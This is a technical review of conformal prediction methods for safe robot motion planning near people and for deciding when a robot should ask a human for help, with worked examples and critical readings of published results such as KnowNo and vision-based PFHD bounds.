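A robot crossing a room needs a set for each moment of the run. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) shows how to obtain a guarantee for the entire run. If the run has T steps and may fail with probability at most δ, the method calibrates a separate radius for each step at the stricter level δ/T. By the union bound, the probability that a person is outside the set at one or more steps is then at most δ. For 20 steps and a total failure probability of 5 per cent, the allowed failure probability is 0.25 per cent per step, which requires at least 399 recorded runs. With 999 runs, each radius is the 998th smallest error for that step.

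The planner then looks for the path that best meets its objective while staying far enough from every predicted position. If the robot must stay at least half a metre from a person and the radius at some step is C metres, the path must stay at least 0.5 + C metres from the predicted position at that step. When the prediction is off by no more than C, the real distance is then at least half a metre. If the planner finds such a path, the whole path is therefore safe with a probability of at least 1 − δ.

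The robot may not find a plan, because predictions get less accurate the further ahead they reach, and the radii grow as a result. Lindemann and colleagues therefore have the robot replan at every step and carry out only the first action of each plan. Then only the one-step-ahead prediction has to be right at each of the T steps, and its errors are much smaller.

The designer can also give each recorded run a single score, its largest error, which avoids dividing δ by T. For a total δ of 5 per cent, 19 runs are then enough. But the same radius must apply to the first step, where predictions are accurate, and to the last.

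All of this assumes that the robot's actions do not change how people move, as Lindemann and colleagues state openly. They consider this roughly true of a self-driving car that drives so cautiously that pedestrians carry on as they would have anyway, and they test the method on a simulated car at a crossing full of pedestrians. The assumption is much stronger for a handover, where the worker watches the robot's arm and times her movement to match.

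### Adjusting the radius after every miss

A robot can correct its radius while it works. Gibbs and Candès introduced this idea in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021), and Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, applied it to robots. Let δ be the target failure level and δ_t the level that the robot uses to choose its radius at step t. After each step it updates

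δ_{t+1} = δ_t + γ(δ − e_t)

where e_t is 1 if the person was outside the set and 0 otherwise, and γ determines how fast the level changes. With δ at 5 per cent and γ at 0.01, a miss lowers the level by 0.95 percentage points, which makes the next sets larger. Each hit raises it by 0.05 points, so nineteen hits cancel one miss.

The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. Over T steps, γ times the difference between the number of misses and δT equals the starting level minus the final level. The level can never fall below −γ, because at a negative level the set is infinitely large and the next step must be a hit. The number of misses is therefore at most

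δT + (δ₀ + γ)/γ

where δ₀ is the starting level. If the robot starts at 5 per cent, it has at most six misses more than 5 per cent of the steps: no more than 11 in 100 steps, or 506 in 10,000. This is true whatever people do, even if they change their habits every minute or try to fool the robot. No exchangeability is needed.

But the result limits only how many misses occur, not when, so they may come at the worst moments. An arm takes 144,000 actions in an eight-hour shift, so a 5 per cent level allows about 7,200 misses, and all of them could fall in handovers. In an extreme case, a robot could meet the long-run target exactly by standing still for nineteen of every twenty steps, because it assumes the person might be anywhere, and acting on the twentieth as if she were absent.

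Dixit and colleagues aim to keep the probability of safety above 1 − δ at every moment, but they prove this only for the average over time. Their proof also covers only predictions one step ahead, although the planner uses predictions several steps ahead as well. The robot can check these longer predictions only several steps after making them, and Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that the past errors may not be distributed like future ones. They test the method on a drone that dodges a flying frisbee. The method suits this task because the frisbee's flight can change quickly and the drone has no data from earlier throws to calibrate on. Its drawback near people is that it learns from failed predictions, which can lead to injuries.

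A follow-up by Gibbs and Candès, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), bounds how far the robot's level strays from the ideal one over a limited period. Turning this into a statement about coverage requires assuming that the probability of a miss changes smoothly with the level. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) studies how much extra prediction error the long-run requirement can cause. According to its review of earlier results, a γ that shrinks at a suitable rate keeps the long-run guarantee and, if the cases are independent and drawn from the same distribution, also makes the radius converge to the right value.

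### Controlling the size of an error

Coverage treats a hand one millimetre outside the set the same as a hand half a metre outside it. *Conformal risk control* instead limits the expected value of a loss that the designer chooses, so larger errors can count for more. *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues, 2026) combines it with a control barrier function, which permits only actions that do not reduce the safety value h too quickly.

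Whether an action is permitted depends on what the person does next, so the robot has to use a prediction of it. Let B be how comfortably the action really meets the condition and B̂ the robot's estimate, with negative values for a violation. Instead of accepting any action with B̂ ≥ 0, the robot demands B̂ ≥ λ, where λ is a safety margin. The loss is the part of the error that the margin fails to absorb:

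loss = max(0, |B − B̂| − λ)

The method chooses the smallest λ that keeps the weighted average loss in past interactions, plus a correction for limited data, below a threshold α. It gives recent data more weight because successive moments of an interaction are not exchangeable. The expected loss is then at most α + β, where β measures how far the data depart from exchangeability. Gonzales and colleagues say β is hard to compute in practice, but expect it to be small if behaviour changes gradually.

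Markov's inequality converts a limit on the average loss into a limit on the probability of an unsafe action, but only with an extra margin. If the loss averages at most 0.01, it exceeds 1 at most 1 per cent of the time. To be 99 per cent safe at a given step, the robot therefore has to add a margin of 1 to λ, even if β is zero.

In the main experiment, a simulated robot crosses a crowd whose movements come from a model trained on real pedestrians. The table shows averages over five situations with 100 runs each.

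| Method | Collisions | Safety violations | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier function without a margin | 38.8% | 81.4% | 96.4% |
| Planner that samples many possible paths | 34.4% | 81.2% | 77.6% |
| Fixed margin | 10.2% | 49.0% | 31.6% |
| Margin adjusted to the situation | 3.0% | 53.2% | 84.8% |

The adjusted margin prevents most collisions without making the robot as cautious as the fixed margin does. The result is much weaker as a guarantee. Gonzales and colleagues aimed for 99 per cent safety and report that the robot did not reach it, because a neural network sets the margin imperfectly during the run. They also expect the method to work less well if people behave differently from the training data. People are likely to do so near a robot, since the pedestrians in the training data never encountered one.

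Even a robot that met the target would offer limited protection, because the 99 per cent applies to a single step of a tenth of a second. If the risks at each step were independent, the chance of at least one violation over a run of 80 steps would be 55 per cent.

### When a new policy changes the people

Suppose the designer records pedestrians in front of a slow car and finds that they stay close to their predicted paths. She calculates a small radius, and the planner uses the extra room to drive faster. Some pedestrians now hesitate or jump back, so the recordings no longer describe how they behave. If she records them again, she gets a different radius, which changes the plan and, in turn, the pedestrians' behavior. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, call this a "chicken-and-egg" problem. Each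 policy update breaks exchangeability, even if the designer calibrated carefully beforehand.

Their solution is to limit how much a single update can change people's behaviour. They assume that people react smoothly: if no command of the new policy differs from the old one by more than some amount d, then no person's position changes by more than β × d, for some known constant β. The radius for the new policy is

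new radius = q + β × d

where q is the radius calculated from data on the old policy. The first term covers people's behaviour so far, and the second covers the most that the update could add.

The new plan depends on the new radius, which in turn depends on how far the new plan differs from the old one. To get out of this circle, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues also assume that the plan changes smoothly with the radius. The two constants multiply to a number κ, and if κ is below 1 and q is no larger than the old radius r, the smallest safe choice is

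new radius = (q + κr)/(1 + κ)

In one simulation, a drone flies among five others, with κ set to 0.6. It starts with a very cautious radius of 8 metres. Data from the first round give a q of about 1.31 metres, so the next radius is (1.31 + 0.6 × 8)/1.6, or about 3.8 metres. After five rounds, the radius is about 1 metre. The designer thus reduces the radius gradually, keeping each change small enough that data from the previous round still support its safety.

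The second simulation, with a car and a pedestrian, compared the new method with planners that lacked the extra term. The target was 90 per cent coverage, with 1,000 runs per round. When the planner recalibrated after each round but ignored the effect of its own update, coverage fell to nearly zero in the early rounds. Coverage also collapsed when the planner calibrated only once. The new method kept coverage at the target while the car's plan improved. Low coverage did not necessarily lead to collisions here, because the simulated pedestrian always moves away from the car. In the drone simulation, none of the methods caused a collision, because the other drones had learned to avoid collisions.

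The smoothness assumption is the weak point. A pedestrian at a kerb may cross in front of a car travelling at 20 kilometres per hour but wait for one at 21, so a tiny change in the car's commands can change her position by several metres. The constant β can also become very large in long runs. If a small difference in someone's position can grow by 10 per cent per step, the formula for β contains a factor of more than 1,000 after 50 steps. The designer can estimate β from data instead, but the guarantee then depends on the accuracy of the estimate. The designer also needs a first policy that is already known to be safe.

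Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prove that the radius settles if κ is below one third and the calibration data are good enough. The radius also settled in the drone simulation, where κ was 0.6, but the theorem does not cover that case. The safety guarantee requires only that κ be below 1.

Their guarantee is stricter in one respect than that of ordinary conformal prediction. It holds with 95 per cent confidence for the calibration data the designer actually has, rather than on average over all the data she might have had. With 1,000 runs, they choose a radius that covers 93.9 per cent of the recorded errors and claim only 90 per cent coverage. To claim 99.99 per cent, the formula they use would require about 150 million runs in every round. A sharper statistical bound reduces this to about 30,000, which is still many encounters with people before each update.

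### Prediction sets from camera images

Thumm and colleagues aim for much higher coverage than the planners described so far. They replace the speed limit of 2 metres per second in SARA shield, the checking layer that stops the arm in time, with sets learned from data. The system works in five steps:

1. Two cameras film the person, and a neural network locates 13 joints in each image and estimates how uncertain each position is.
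2. The program combines the two images into a three-dimensional pose and carries the uncertainty over.
3. From the last two seconds of poses, a second network predicts the next 0.4 seconds, again with an uncertainty for every joint.
4. Conformal prediction turns each uncertainty into the radius of a sphere.
5. The shield checks whether the arm could touch any body part inside these spheres before it stops.

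In the fourth step, the score of a calibration case is the error divided by the predicted uncertainty. If almost all errors are less than eight times the predicted uncertainty, a joint with an uncertainty of 2 centimetres gets a radius of 16 centimetres, and a half-hidden joint with an uncertainty of 5 centimetres gets a radius of 40 centimetres. The sets are therefore larger when the cameras see the person less clearly. Thumm and colleagues calibrate a separate factor for each joint and each future moment, at the 99.99 per cent level.

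They tested the system on Human3.6M, a public collection of recorded human movements. Their PFHD bound rests on the 436 test cases in which a joint left its sphere. The 265 billion simulated placements of these cases led to four dangerous failures, a rate of 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹. Because four events are few, the calculation uses an upper confidence limit, which works out at about 8.1 × 10⁻¹¹. With 900,000 checks per hour and at most 1.3 per cent failed predictions, the result is

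900,000 × 0.013 × 8.1 × 10⁻¹¹ ≈ 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour

The table compares these sets with three alternatives. The standard's model starts from a calibrated estimate of the current pose and lets each joint move at up to 2 metres per second.

| Prediction sets | Median volume (m³) | Volume exceeded by the largest 5% (m³) | Dangerous failures | PFHD bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard's speed limit | 0.686 | 3.244 | 0 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
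| One conformal factor for all joints and moments | 0.413 | 6.352 | 0 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| A factor for each joint and moment | 0.090 | 0.651 | 4 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Predicted uncertainty without calibration | 0.011 | 0.174 | 24,722 | 1.6 × 10⁻² |

The learned sets have a median volume 7.6 times smaller than the standard's, which for a sphere means about half the radius. Without calibration, a network's own estimate of its uncertainty gives a bound of about one dangerous failure every 62 hours (last row).

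With the smaller sets, the bound is only just below the limit of 10⁻⁶. By the same calculation, five dangerous failures instead of four among the 265 billion placements would have raised it to about 1.03 × 10⁻⁶. A designer who wanted a wider margin could use a single factor for all joints and moments. The bound would then be fifty times lower and the typical set still smaller than the standard's, but the largest sets would be about twice as big and would presumably stop the arm more often.

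### What the 99.999 per cent leaves out

The study states its bound with 99.999 per cent confidence, but this figure accounts only for chance variation in the test data and the simulated placements. All the test movements come from one person, and the calibration data are half the recordings of another. The coverage target was one miss in 10,000 joint positions, and the actual rate for the test person was 1.6 in 10,000. That is a good result for a person new to the system, but it doesn't show how much the rate varies between people. Replaying 436 failures 265 billion times tested many placements but added no new kinds of movement.

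Leaving out movements faster than 2 metres per second is consistent with the standard's model, which assumes that nobody moves faster. But a learned model is supposed to describe how people actually move, and its worst errors could well occur in sudden movements. People and the arm were also recorded separately, so nobody in the simulation flinches, waits for the gripper or reaches around it.

The system assumes that exactly one person is always in view. Its median prediction time on a powerful computer is 66 milliseconds, longer than the 40 milliseconds between frames, and Thumm and colleagues leave guaranteed response times to future work. They report that in trials with a real robot arm, the arm always stopped before the person could reach it, but they don't give the number of trials.

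For certification, the machine-safety standard requires protection against hardware faults, software errors and failures with a common cause, in addition to a low PFHD. The system has a single chain from camera to shield with no backup, so on its own it can't meet the requirement to remain safe after a fault.

### Noticing unfamiliar situations

Conformal prediction does not itself detect when exchangeability fails. If a worker in a bulky winter coat looks unlike anyone in the calibration data, the program will still draw a sphere around her elbow. Designers therefore add a monitor for inputs that are *out of distribution*, meaning unlike the data used for training or calibration.

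The monitor in the vision-based study scores how unfamiliar each camera image and each sequence of poses is, based on how the network's output would change if its parameters changed slightly. Thumm and colleagues set the threshold so that about 10 per cent of ordinary inputs also exceed it. These false alarms would usually prevent the system from making a prediction, because each prediction needs 50 acceptable poses in a row. Even if the monitor rejected only 5 per cent of images, at least one of the last 50 poses would be missing 92 per cent of the time.

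The program therefore replaces a rejected pose with the pose it had predicted for that moment. It accepts a new prediction only if the last three poses came from real images, which prevents it from repeatedly basing predictions on its own earlier ones. Compared with discarding everything after a rejected image, this reduces interruptions by 24 per cent and raises the average prediction error by 1.9 per cent. The conformal guarantee does not cover predictions made from substituted poses.

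The monitor separates images of people from images of tigers almost perfectly and recognises movements whose frames are in the wrong order, but these are easy tests. In the main evaluation, it caught only two of the 436 failed predictions. The other 434 occurred on inputs that it classified as familiar, so a monitor of this kind can't replace wide enough sets.

An unfamiliarity score can still serve as a warning. *SPARC* (Hossain, Teusch and Müller, 2026) calculates one in a single pass through a network that predicts human movement. On Human3.6M, the 10% of cases with the highest scores had errors 1.79 times the average. A robot could slow down in such cases or ask a helper. Hossain and colleagues note that the score has no formal guarantee.

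### Coverage on average and case by case

Conformal prediction guarantees coverage averaged over all cases, so the guarantee can hold even if the predictions are always wrong in one situation. Suppose a worker spends 95 per cent of her time sorting parts and 5 per cent reaching towards the arm. A predictor that is always right while she sorts and always wrong while she reaches has 95 per cent coverage, but it is useless while she is reaching, which is the only time she could be hurt.

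Hossain and colleagues note that strong guarantees for individual cases remain difficult in general. A practical compromise is to sort the cases into groups and calibrate each group separately. *SPARC* includes the option of grouping cases by how unfamiliar they are. Sorting by activity would solve the problem in the example, but each group needs enough data of its own. If one recorded movement in 100 is a reach towards the arm, 99.99 per cent coverage for reaches requires about a million recorded movements.

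Coverage can also be an average over body parts and moments. The sets in *SPARC* contain each coordinate of each joint at each moment with 95 per cent probability, but the probability that the whole body stays inside throughout can be much lower. A prediction for 13 joints at 10 moments, as in the vision-based study, has 130 positions that could be outside. With a miss rate of 5 per cent each, an average of 6.5 positions per prediction would be outside, and the union bound gives no guarantee for the body as a whole. Thumm and colleagues therefore count a prediction as failed if even one joint leaves its sphere at any moment.

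It also matters whether the designer measures errors in real space, where collisions happen. Thumm and colleagues cite a method that calibrates its sets within a neural network's internal representation of movement. The target was 95 per cent, but the sets contained only 79.3 per cent of the real poses.

### From 5 per cent to one in a million hours

A failure level of 5 per cent is common in this literature, and some of the studies above use 10 per cent. At 5 per cent, a robot that makes 120 handovers an hour would fail to predict the person's movement in six of them. To reach a PFHD of 10⁻⁶, its designer would have to show that no more than one in six million of these failures leads to dangerous contact.

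The designer can't close this gap by raising the coverage alone. At 120 handovers an hour, the limit corresponds to a failure probability of about 8 × 10⁻⁹ per handover. Conformal prediction would need about 120 million exchangeable handovers to calibrate at that level, or a million hours of recordings. The method doesn't require her to assume how people's movements are distributed, but it can't provide evidence about rare events from data that don't contain them.

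The vision-based study meets the limit only by combining coverage with a second factor, the probability that a failed prediction is dangerous. Even at 99.99 per cent coverage for each joint, its calculation allows for 11,700 failed predictions an hour, but only about one in 12 billion of these is expected to be dangerous. Most failures are harmless because the person is nowhere near the arm or the joint is only slightly outside its sphere. Without calibration, a failed prediction was about 6,000 times more likely to end in dangerous contact. The estimate of one in 12 billion, however, comes from a simulation.

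## When should a robot ask a person before acting?

A prediction set can contain possible actions instead of possible positions of a hand. If the set contains only one action, the robot carries it out, and if it contains several, the robot asks a person to choose.

### Two bowls and a microwave

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced this rule for robots that plan with a large language model, in a method called KnowNo. In one example, a metal bowl and a plastic bowl are on a counter, and a person tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave. The plastic bowl is safe to microwave, but the metal one could start a fire.

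Suppose the language model gives the hypothetical scores below to the possible next steps, and the robot treats every step that scores at least 0.20 as plausible.

| Possible next step | Score if told "the bowl" | Score if told "the plastic bowl" |
|---|---|---|
| Put the plastic bowl in the microwave | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Put the metal bowl in the microwave | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| Put the plastic bowl in the recycling bin | 0.08 | 0.02 |
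| Put the metal bowl in the landfill bin | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| An option not listed here | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Two steps reach the threshold with the vague instruction, so the robot asks which bowl the person means. It acts on the clear instruction because only one step reaches the threshold. If the threshold were 0.40, the robot would act on the vague instruction too. It would pick the right bowl this time, but with scores this close it could easily pick the wrong one next time.

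To produce the scores, the language model first writes four possible steps. The program adds the fifth option, shuffles the list and asks the model for the letter of the correct one. Each option's score is the probability the model gives its letter. Ren and colleagues use letters because the probability of a whole sentence depends heavily on its length, so a short description could score higher than a longer one of a better action.

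### Setting the threshold

Language models are often confident when they are wrong, so a designer can't choose the threshold from the scores alone. Ren and colleagues calibrate it on 400 scenarios for which they know the right option, and record the model's score for that option in each. If the robot is allowed to fail in 15 per cent of cases, they set the threshold at the 60th lowest of these scores. By conformal prediction, with low scores in place of large errors, the right option in a new scenario scores below the threshold less than 15 per cent of the time.

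That figure is an average over all the calibration samples the designer might have drawn. Ren and colleagues want 99 per cent confidence that it holds for the sample they have, so they lower the threshold to about the 44th lowest score. This makes the sets larger, so the robot asks more often.

If the helper always answers correctly, the guarantee about sets also applies to tasks. The robot carries out the right action if it is the only one in the set, and the helper picks it if there are others. The robot can therefore fail only if the right action is missing, which happens in at most 15 per cent of scenarios. Even then, a helper who is asked can stop the robot, so the dangerous case is a set whose only action is wrong.

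The guarantee still holds with a bad language model, but the robot asks for help more often. Ren and colleagues ran the same kitchen tasks with PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the letters D and E, whatever options they stood for. Plans were correct in 87 per cent of cases with both models, against a target of 85 per cent, but the robot had to ask in 67 per cent of cases with PaLM 2 and 86 per cent with GPT-3.5.

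### Tasks with several steps

Because the risk of a mistake adds up over the steps of a task, Ren and colleagues calibrate on whole tasks. Each calibration task's score is the lowest score that the model gave to the right action at any step. If the right actions scored 0.70, 0.25 and 0.60, the task's score is 0.25. At every step of a new task, the robot uses the same threshold, calculated from these task scores. If the lowest-scoring right action in the new task reaches the threshold, the right actions at all the other steps do too, so a target of 85 per cent applies to the whole task.

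The calibration tasks include only situations that follow from correct actions. A deployed robot that makes a mistake can end up in situations the data don't cover, where its prediction sets may be unreliable. This doesn't affect the guarantee, because a task with a mistake already counts as one of the permitted failures.

Sometimes more than one action is acceptable, for example when someone asks for a soda and there are a Coke and a Sprite on the table. The set then only has to contain the acceptable action with the highest score, but the proof also requires the helper to choose that action. A person who prefers Sprite might choose it even if the Coke has the higher score, and in a longer task that choice could lead to situations the calibration data don't represent.

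### How often the robots asked

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on a robot arm that sorted toy food according to a person's partly unstated tastes, and on a mobile robot in an office kitchen. They compared it with a simpler method that selects options from the highest score down until their total score reaches a set threshold. They chose the threshold so that both methods produced the same share of correct plans.

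| Task | Method | Correct plan | Task completed | Tasks with a query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy food, target 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| | Summed scores | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, target 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| | Summed scores | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

In the kitchen, 87 per cent of the robot's plans were correct, but it completed only 76 per cent of its tasks because it couldn't always carry out the action it had chosen. The theorem assumes that it can, so the result doesn't contradict the proof, but anyone who relied on the 85 per cent would have expected the robot to complete more tasks.

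Most of the queries in the kitchen also did not lead to an additional correct plan. Per 100 tasks, KnowNo made 67 queries and produced about 25 more correct plans than it would have without asking. Some of the queries that made no difference were still reasonable. A robot that guesses between two bowls is right half the time, so half of its questions about bowls only confirm its guess.

KnowNo doesn't limit how often the robot may ask. Ren and colleagues prove that it keeps the average number of options in a set as small as possible if the model's scores are true probabilities, but that doesn't necessarily keep queries rare. Suppose two robots both have sets with two options on average. One always has two options, so it asks every time. The other has one option in three quarters of cases and five in the rest, so it asks only a quarter of the time.

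### Limiting mistakes and queries together

*Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction* (Lidard, Pham and colleagues, 2024) lets the designer limit both. The robot predicts what the person might intend, plans an action for each plausible intention, and asks only if the actions differ. If it can't tell whether the person is collecting vegetables or produce, but a carrot would go in the same bin either way, it puts the carrot there without asking.

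The designer can adjust the threshold and a second number, the temperature, which makes the predictor's scores more similar or more extreme. Lidard and colleagues try 2,000 thresholds with five temperatures, or 10,000 settings. For every setting, they test two hypotheses on 400 calibration scenarios:

- The right action is missing from the set more often than allowed.
- The robot asks more often than allowed.

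The method keeps a setting only if the data are strong enough to reject two hypotheses, that the right action is missing too often and that the robot asks too often. In an invented example, the right action may be missing in at most 15 per cent of scenarios, and the robot may ask in at most 30 per cent.

| Threshold | Right action missing | Queries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 55 of 400 | 60 of 400 | Too many possible mistakes |
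| 0.20 | 40 of 400 | 90 of 400 | Both limits met |
| 0.10 | 20 of 400 | 130 of 400 | Too many queries |

In the first row, the right action is missing in 13.75 per cent of scenarios, which is below the limit. But a setting with a true rate of 15 per cent would do at least this well about 27 per cent of the time, so the evidence is too weak to show that the true rate is below the limit. In the second row, the corresponding probabilities are about 0.2 per cent for missing actions and 0.05 per cent for queries, so the designer can reject both hypotheses. Lidard and colleagues use a somewhat stricter test than this.

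If 10,000 settings are tested and each unsuitable one has a 1 per cent chance of passing, around 100 could pass by luck. To avoid this, Lidard and colleagues test the settings in a fixed order from a small number of starting points, and divide the permitted 1 per cent chance of error only among those starting points. For a task with one decision, both limits then hold with 99 per cent confidence.

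The result is weaker for tasks with several decisions. After a wrong action, the robot may be in a situation unlike the calibration data and ask for help more often than it did during calibration. The guaranteed limit on queries is therefore the sum of the two limits, or 45 per cent in the example. To guarantee a limit of 30 per cent, the designer would have to calibrate the queries at 15 per cent.

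If no setting passes both tests, the method returns none. Lidard and colleagues show this in a simulation where two vehicles have to pass through narrow hallways. As both limits tighten, fewer settings meet them, until none do.

Some pairs of limits on queries and mistakes cannot both be met with a given predictor. In one experiment, a two-armed robot made a single decision about where to put an object, and without help it chose correctly 40 per cent of the time. Each query can correct at most one decision, so the robot must ask in at least 35 per cent of cases to reach 75 per cent. If the designer allows queries in only 20 per cent of cases, searching through more settings won't help. She has to accept more queries or more mistakes, or find a better predictor. More calibration data can help only if a setting meets both limits and the first sample was too small to confirm it.

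The next table compares the method with KnowNo when both aim for the same share of correct plans.

| Task | Correct without help | Risk-calibrated: correct / queries | KnowNo: correct / queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing in hallways (simulated) | 59% | 86% / 27% | 87% / 58% |
| Sorting household objects | 58% | 76% / 87% | 75% / 98% |
| Sorting with two arms | 40% | 75% / 85% | 75% / 93% |

The number of queries fell by half in the simulated hallways but only slightly on the real robots. The two-armed robot asked in 85 per cent of cases, when a perfect choice of questions would have needed 35 per cent. In the hallways, a better predictor reduced the queries from 27 to 4 per cent at about the same success rate.

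In a simulated household, the method reportedly got 86 per cent of plans right without making any queries, compared with 61 per cent for the robot that never asks. This gap is hard to explain, because two robots that make no queries should do about equally well unless the adjusted settings change which action the robot prefers.

### Unclear instructions and incapable robots

A helper's answer is useless if the robot can't do what the helper chooses. Someone may explain that a block belongs in the front left hole when the robot has only learned to reach the back ones. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, therefore connect the query rule to the movements that the robot can actually produce. Before acting, their robot goes through four steps:

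1. A policy trained on human demonstrations proposes ten movements.
2. A learned model of the surroundings predicts what the camera would see after each movement.
3. A model that processes both images and text describes each predicted outcome in words.
4. A second such model scores how well each description fits the instruction. It also scores the option "none of the above".

Conformal calibration again turns the scores into a set of options. If the set contains a single movement, the robot carries it out. If it contains several, the robot asks a question in words, adds the answer to the instruction and scores the movements again. If only "none of the above" remains, the robot asks the person to take over the controls. A small additional policy then learns from the person's corrections how to adjust the original movements.

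Suppose someone asks the robot to put a block in the hole on the side of their dominant hand, and all ten proposed movements end in the right-hand hole. If the model is asked directly, it may rate these movements as almost certainly correct, because most people are right-handed. Yuan and colleagues instead have it list what the person might mean, estimate the probability of each meaning, and score the movements separately for each one. If the model assigns some probability to left-handedness, "none of the above" also gets a substantial score, and the robot asks the person. If the answer is "left", none of the ten movements is correct, so the robot requests a takeover.

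The set must contain every acceptable movement, whereas KnowNo requires only one. If someone says "move the cup to a bin", the robot therefore asks which bin they prefer instead of choosing one. This keeps it from guessing an unstated wish, but it also means the robot asks questions that don't help a person who has no preference.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on a real robot arm that put a cup into one of two bins or inserted a block into one of two holes. Each percentage below comes from 20 trials.

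| Version of the robot | Cup, clear instruction | Cup, ambiguous | Block, clear instruction | Block, ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 35% | 35% | 30% | 30% |
| Chooses the movement with the best score | 80% | 50% | 65% | 40% |
| Also asks questions | 85% | 65% | 70% | 55% |
| Also learns from corrections | 90% | 80% | 75% | 70% |

When instructions are clear, most of the improvement comes from choosing among ten movements. Asking questions helps more when instructions are ambiguous, but the gain of 15 percentage points is only three trials out of 20 in each task.

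The method also kept takeovers short. The person intervened for about 6 per cent of the steps in the cup task and 5 per cent in the block task, counting each question in words as one step. When people watched the robot and stepped in whenever they wanted, the figures were 10 and 6 per cent. A method in which the robot asked for help whenever several neural networks disagreed needed intervention for 16 and 26 per cent of the steps. Networks can suggest different ways to grasp a cup that would all work, so disagreement is often a poor reason to interrupt someone.

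The target was 85 per cent, but the final robot succeeded in only 72.5 per cent of the block trials. The theorem concerns whether the set contains all the right options, and it assumes that the predicted images and their descriptions are correct, so the lower success rate doesn't refute it. The success rate also leaves out cases in which the robot rightly asked for a takeover. The guarantee is fairly loose because it relies on 80 calibration cases and holds only on average over possible samples. With that many cases, there is about a one in ten chance that the true coverage is below 80 per cent.

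### Failed tasks and injuries

In all three methods, the designer decides what counts as success when labelling the calibration data. The guarantee gives every failure the same weight, whether the robot puts a Coke in the wrong drawer or a metal bowl in the microwave. A target of 85 per cent success allows 150 failures in 1,000 tasks. If 20 of those tasks involve a dangerous option, the robot could fail all 20 and still meet the target.

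A designer could calibrate the robot directly on how often it chooses a dangerous action, because the method of Lidard and colleagues accepts any measure of loss between 0 and 1. But even if the robot made no dangerous choices in 400 scenarios, she could conclude with 99 per cent confidence only that the rate is below about 1.1 per cent. For a robot that makes 120 such decisions an hour, a rate at that limit would mean more than one dangerous choice per hour.

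The guarantee also depends on an accurate written description of the scene, which KnowNo's language model uses to plan and which Ren and colleagues assume is correct. If the camera system misidentifies the metal bowl as plastic, the robot may confidently choose the wrong bowl. The calibration scenarios must resemble the robot's later work as well. In the kitchen experiment, they came from a list of 18 objects and seven types of instruction, and the language model GPT-4 wrote some of the instructions.

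The right action must also be available. In KnowNo, the helper can supply a missing action if "an option not listed here" is in the set. Lidard and colleagues assume that the person's intention is on a finite list and that the person can explain it when asked. All these results assume that the person answers correctly.

A robot that works near people needs a shield that checks every movement, even if it asks good questions about its tasks. It can correctly choose the plastic bowl and still injure someone by hitting them while carrying it to the microwave. The shield can prevent this, but it would let the robot put the metal bowl in the microwave as long as nobody was in the way.

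### Learning when to ask

Other researchers let the robot learn when to ask, without a guarantee on its mistakes or queries. The agent of Singi and colleagues, which calls for help when outcomes could vary widely, estimates this variation during training. For each state and action, it learns the expected return Q and the expected squared return M. The variance is then

Var(R) = M − Q²

If an action leads to a return of 0 or 10 with equal probability, Q is 5, M is 50 and the variance is 25. The agent can learn M in much the same way as Q, by combining the reward r from one step with its estimates for the next:

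M = r² + 2γrQ′ + γ²M′

where γ is the discount factor and Q′ and M′ are the estimates for the next state and action. (The formula printed in the paper leaves out the r in the middle term.)

The agent therefore needs no helper during training. Singi and colleagues compared it with an agent that learned when to call the helper by making about 70,000 calls in training. On the map where some places look alike, the variance-based agent did better when both could make only a few calls. The agent trained with the helper did better on a map with a risky shortcut, because it had learned to head for the shortcut and ask for help there.

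Variance has a serious weakness as a warning sign. If the agent is certain to crash and lose 10 points, Q is −10 and M is 100, so the variance, M − Q², is zero. The agent would not ask for help, even if a helper could see a way to avoid the crash. Singi and colleagues argue that help is less useful when the outcome is certain, but this is true only if the helper has no better option than the agent.

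A designer can also penalize the robot for asking for help. Igbinedion (2023), in *Learning When to Ask for Help*, trained a policy that decides at every step whether a robot should navigate a building on its own or hand over to a person. Training rewarded the policy for reaching the goal and penalized it for using the person's time. Without help, the robot reached its goal in 52 per cent of simulated runs. With help and no penalty, it succeeded in 96 per cent, but the person controlled 71 per cent of the steps. With a medium penalty, it succeeded in 91 per cent of runs and the person controlled 30 per cent of the steps. With a high penalty, these figures fell to 62 and 13 per cent.

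The helper in these runs was a shortest-path program. When a real person helped instead, in a simulated model of an unfamiliar building, the robot succeeded in 93 per cent of runs, apparently 13 out of 14, and the person controlled 23 per cent of the steps. On its own, the robot had succeeded in less than 10 per cent of runs. These are good results, but the designer can't calculate in advance how many queries a given penalty will produce.

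Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, train a policy that also considers whether the particular person answering will be able to help, which neither of the previous policies does. Their robot explores unknown terrain while an operator supervises it remotely. From simulated missions, the policy learns to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how much it would make after an intervention. It tends to alert the operator when the robot is unlikely to recover by itself and the operator's help is likely to make a difference.

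Twenty people, mostly novices, each supervised a real four-legged robot for three ten-minute sessions while also checking images of objects it had found. In one session the robot sent no alerts. In another it followed a fixed rule and sent an alert when it had hardly moved for 12 seconds or had found no new ground for 10 seconds. In the remaining session it used the learned policy.

| Average per session | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned policy |
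|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
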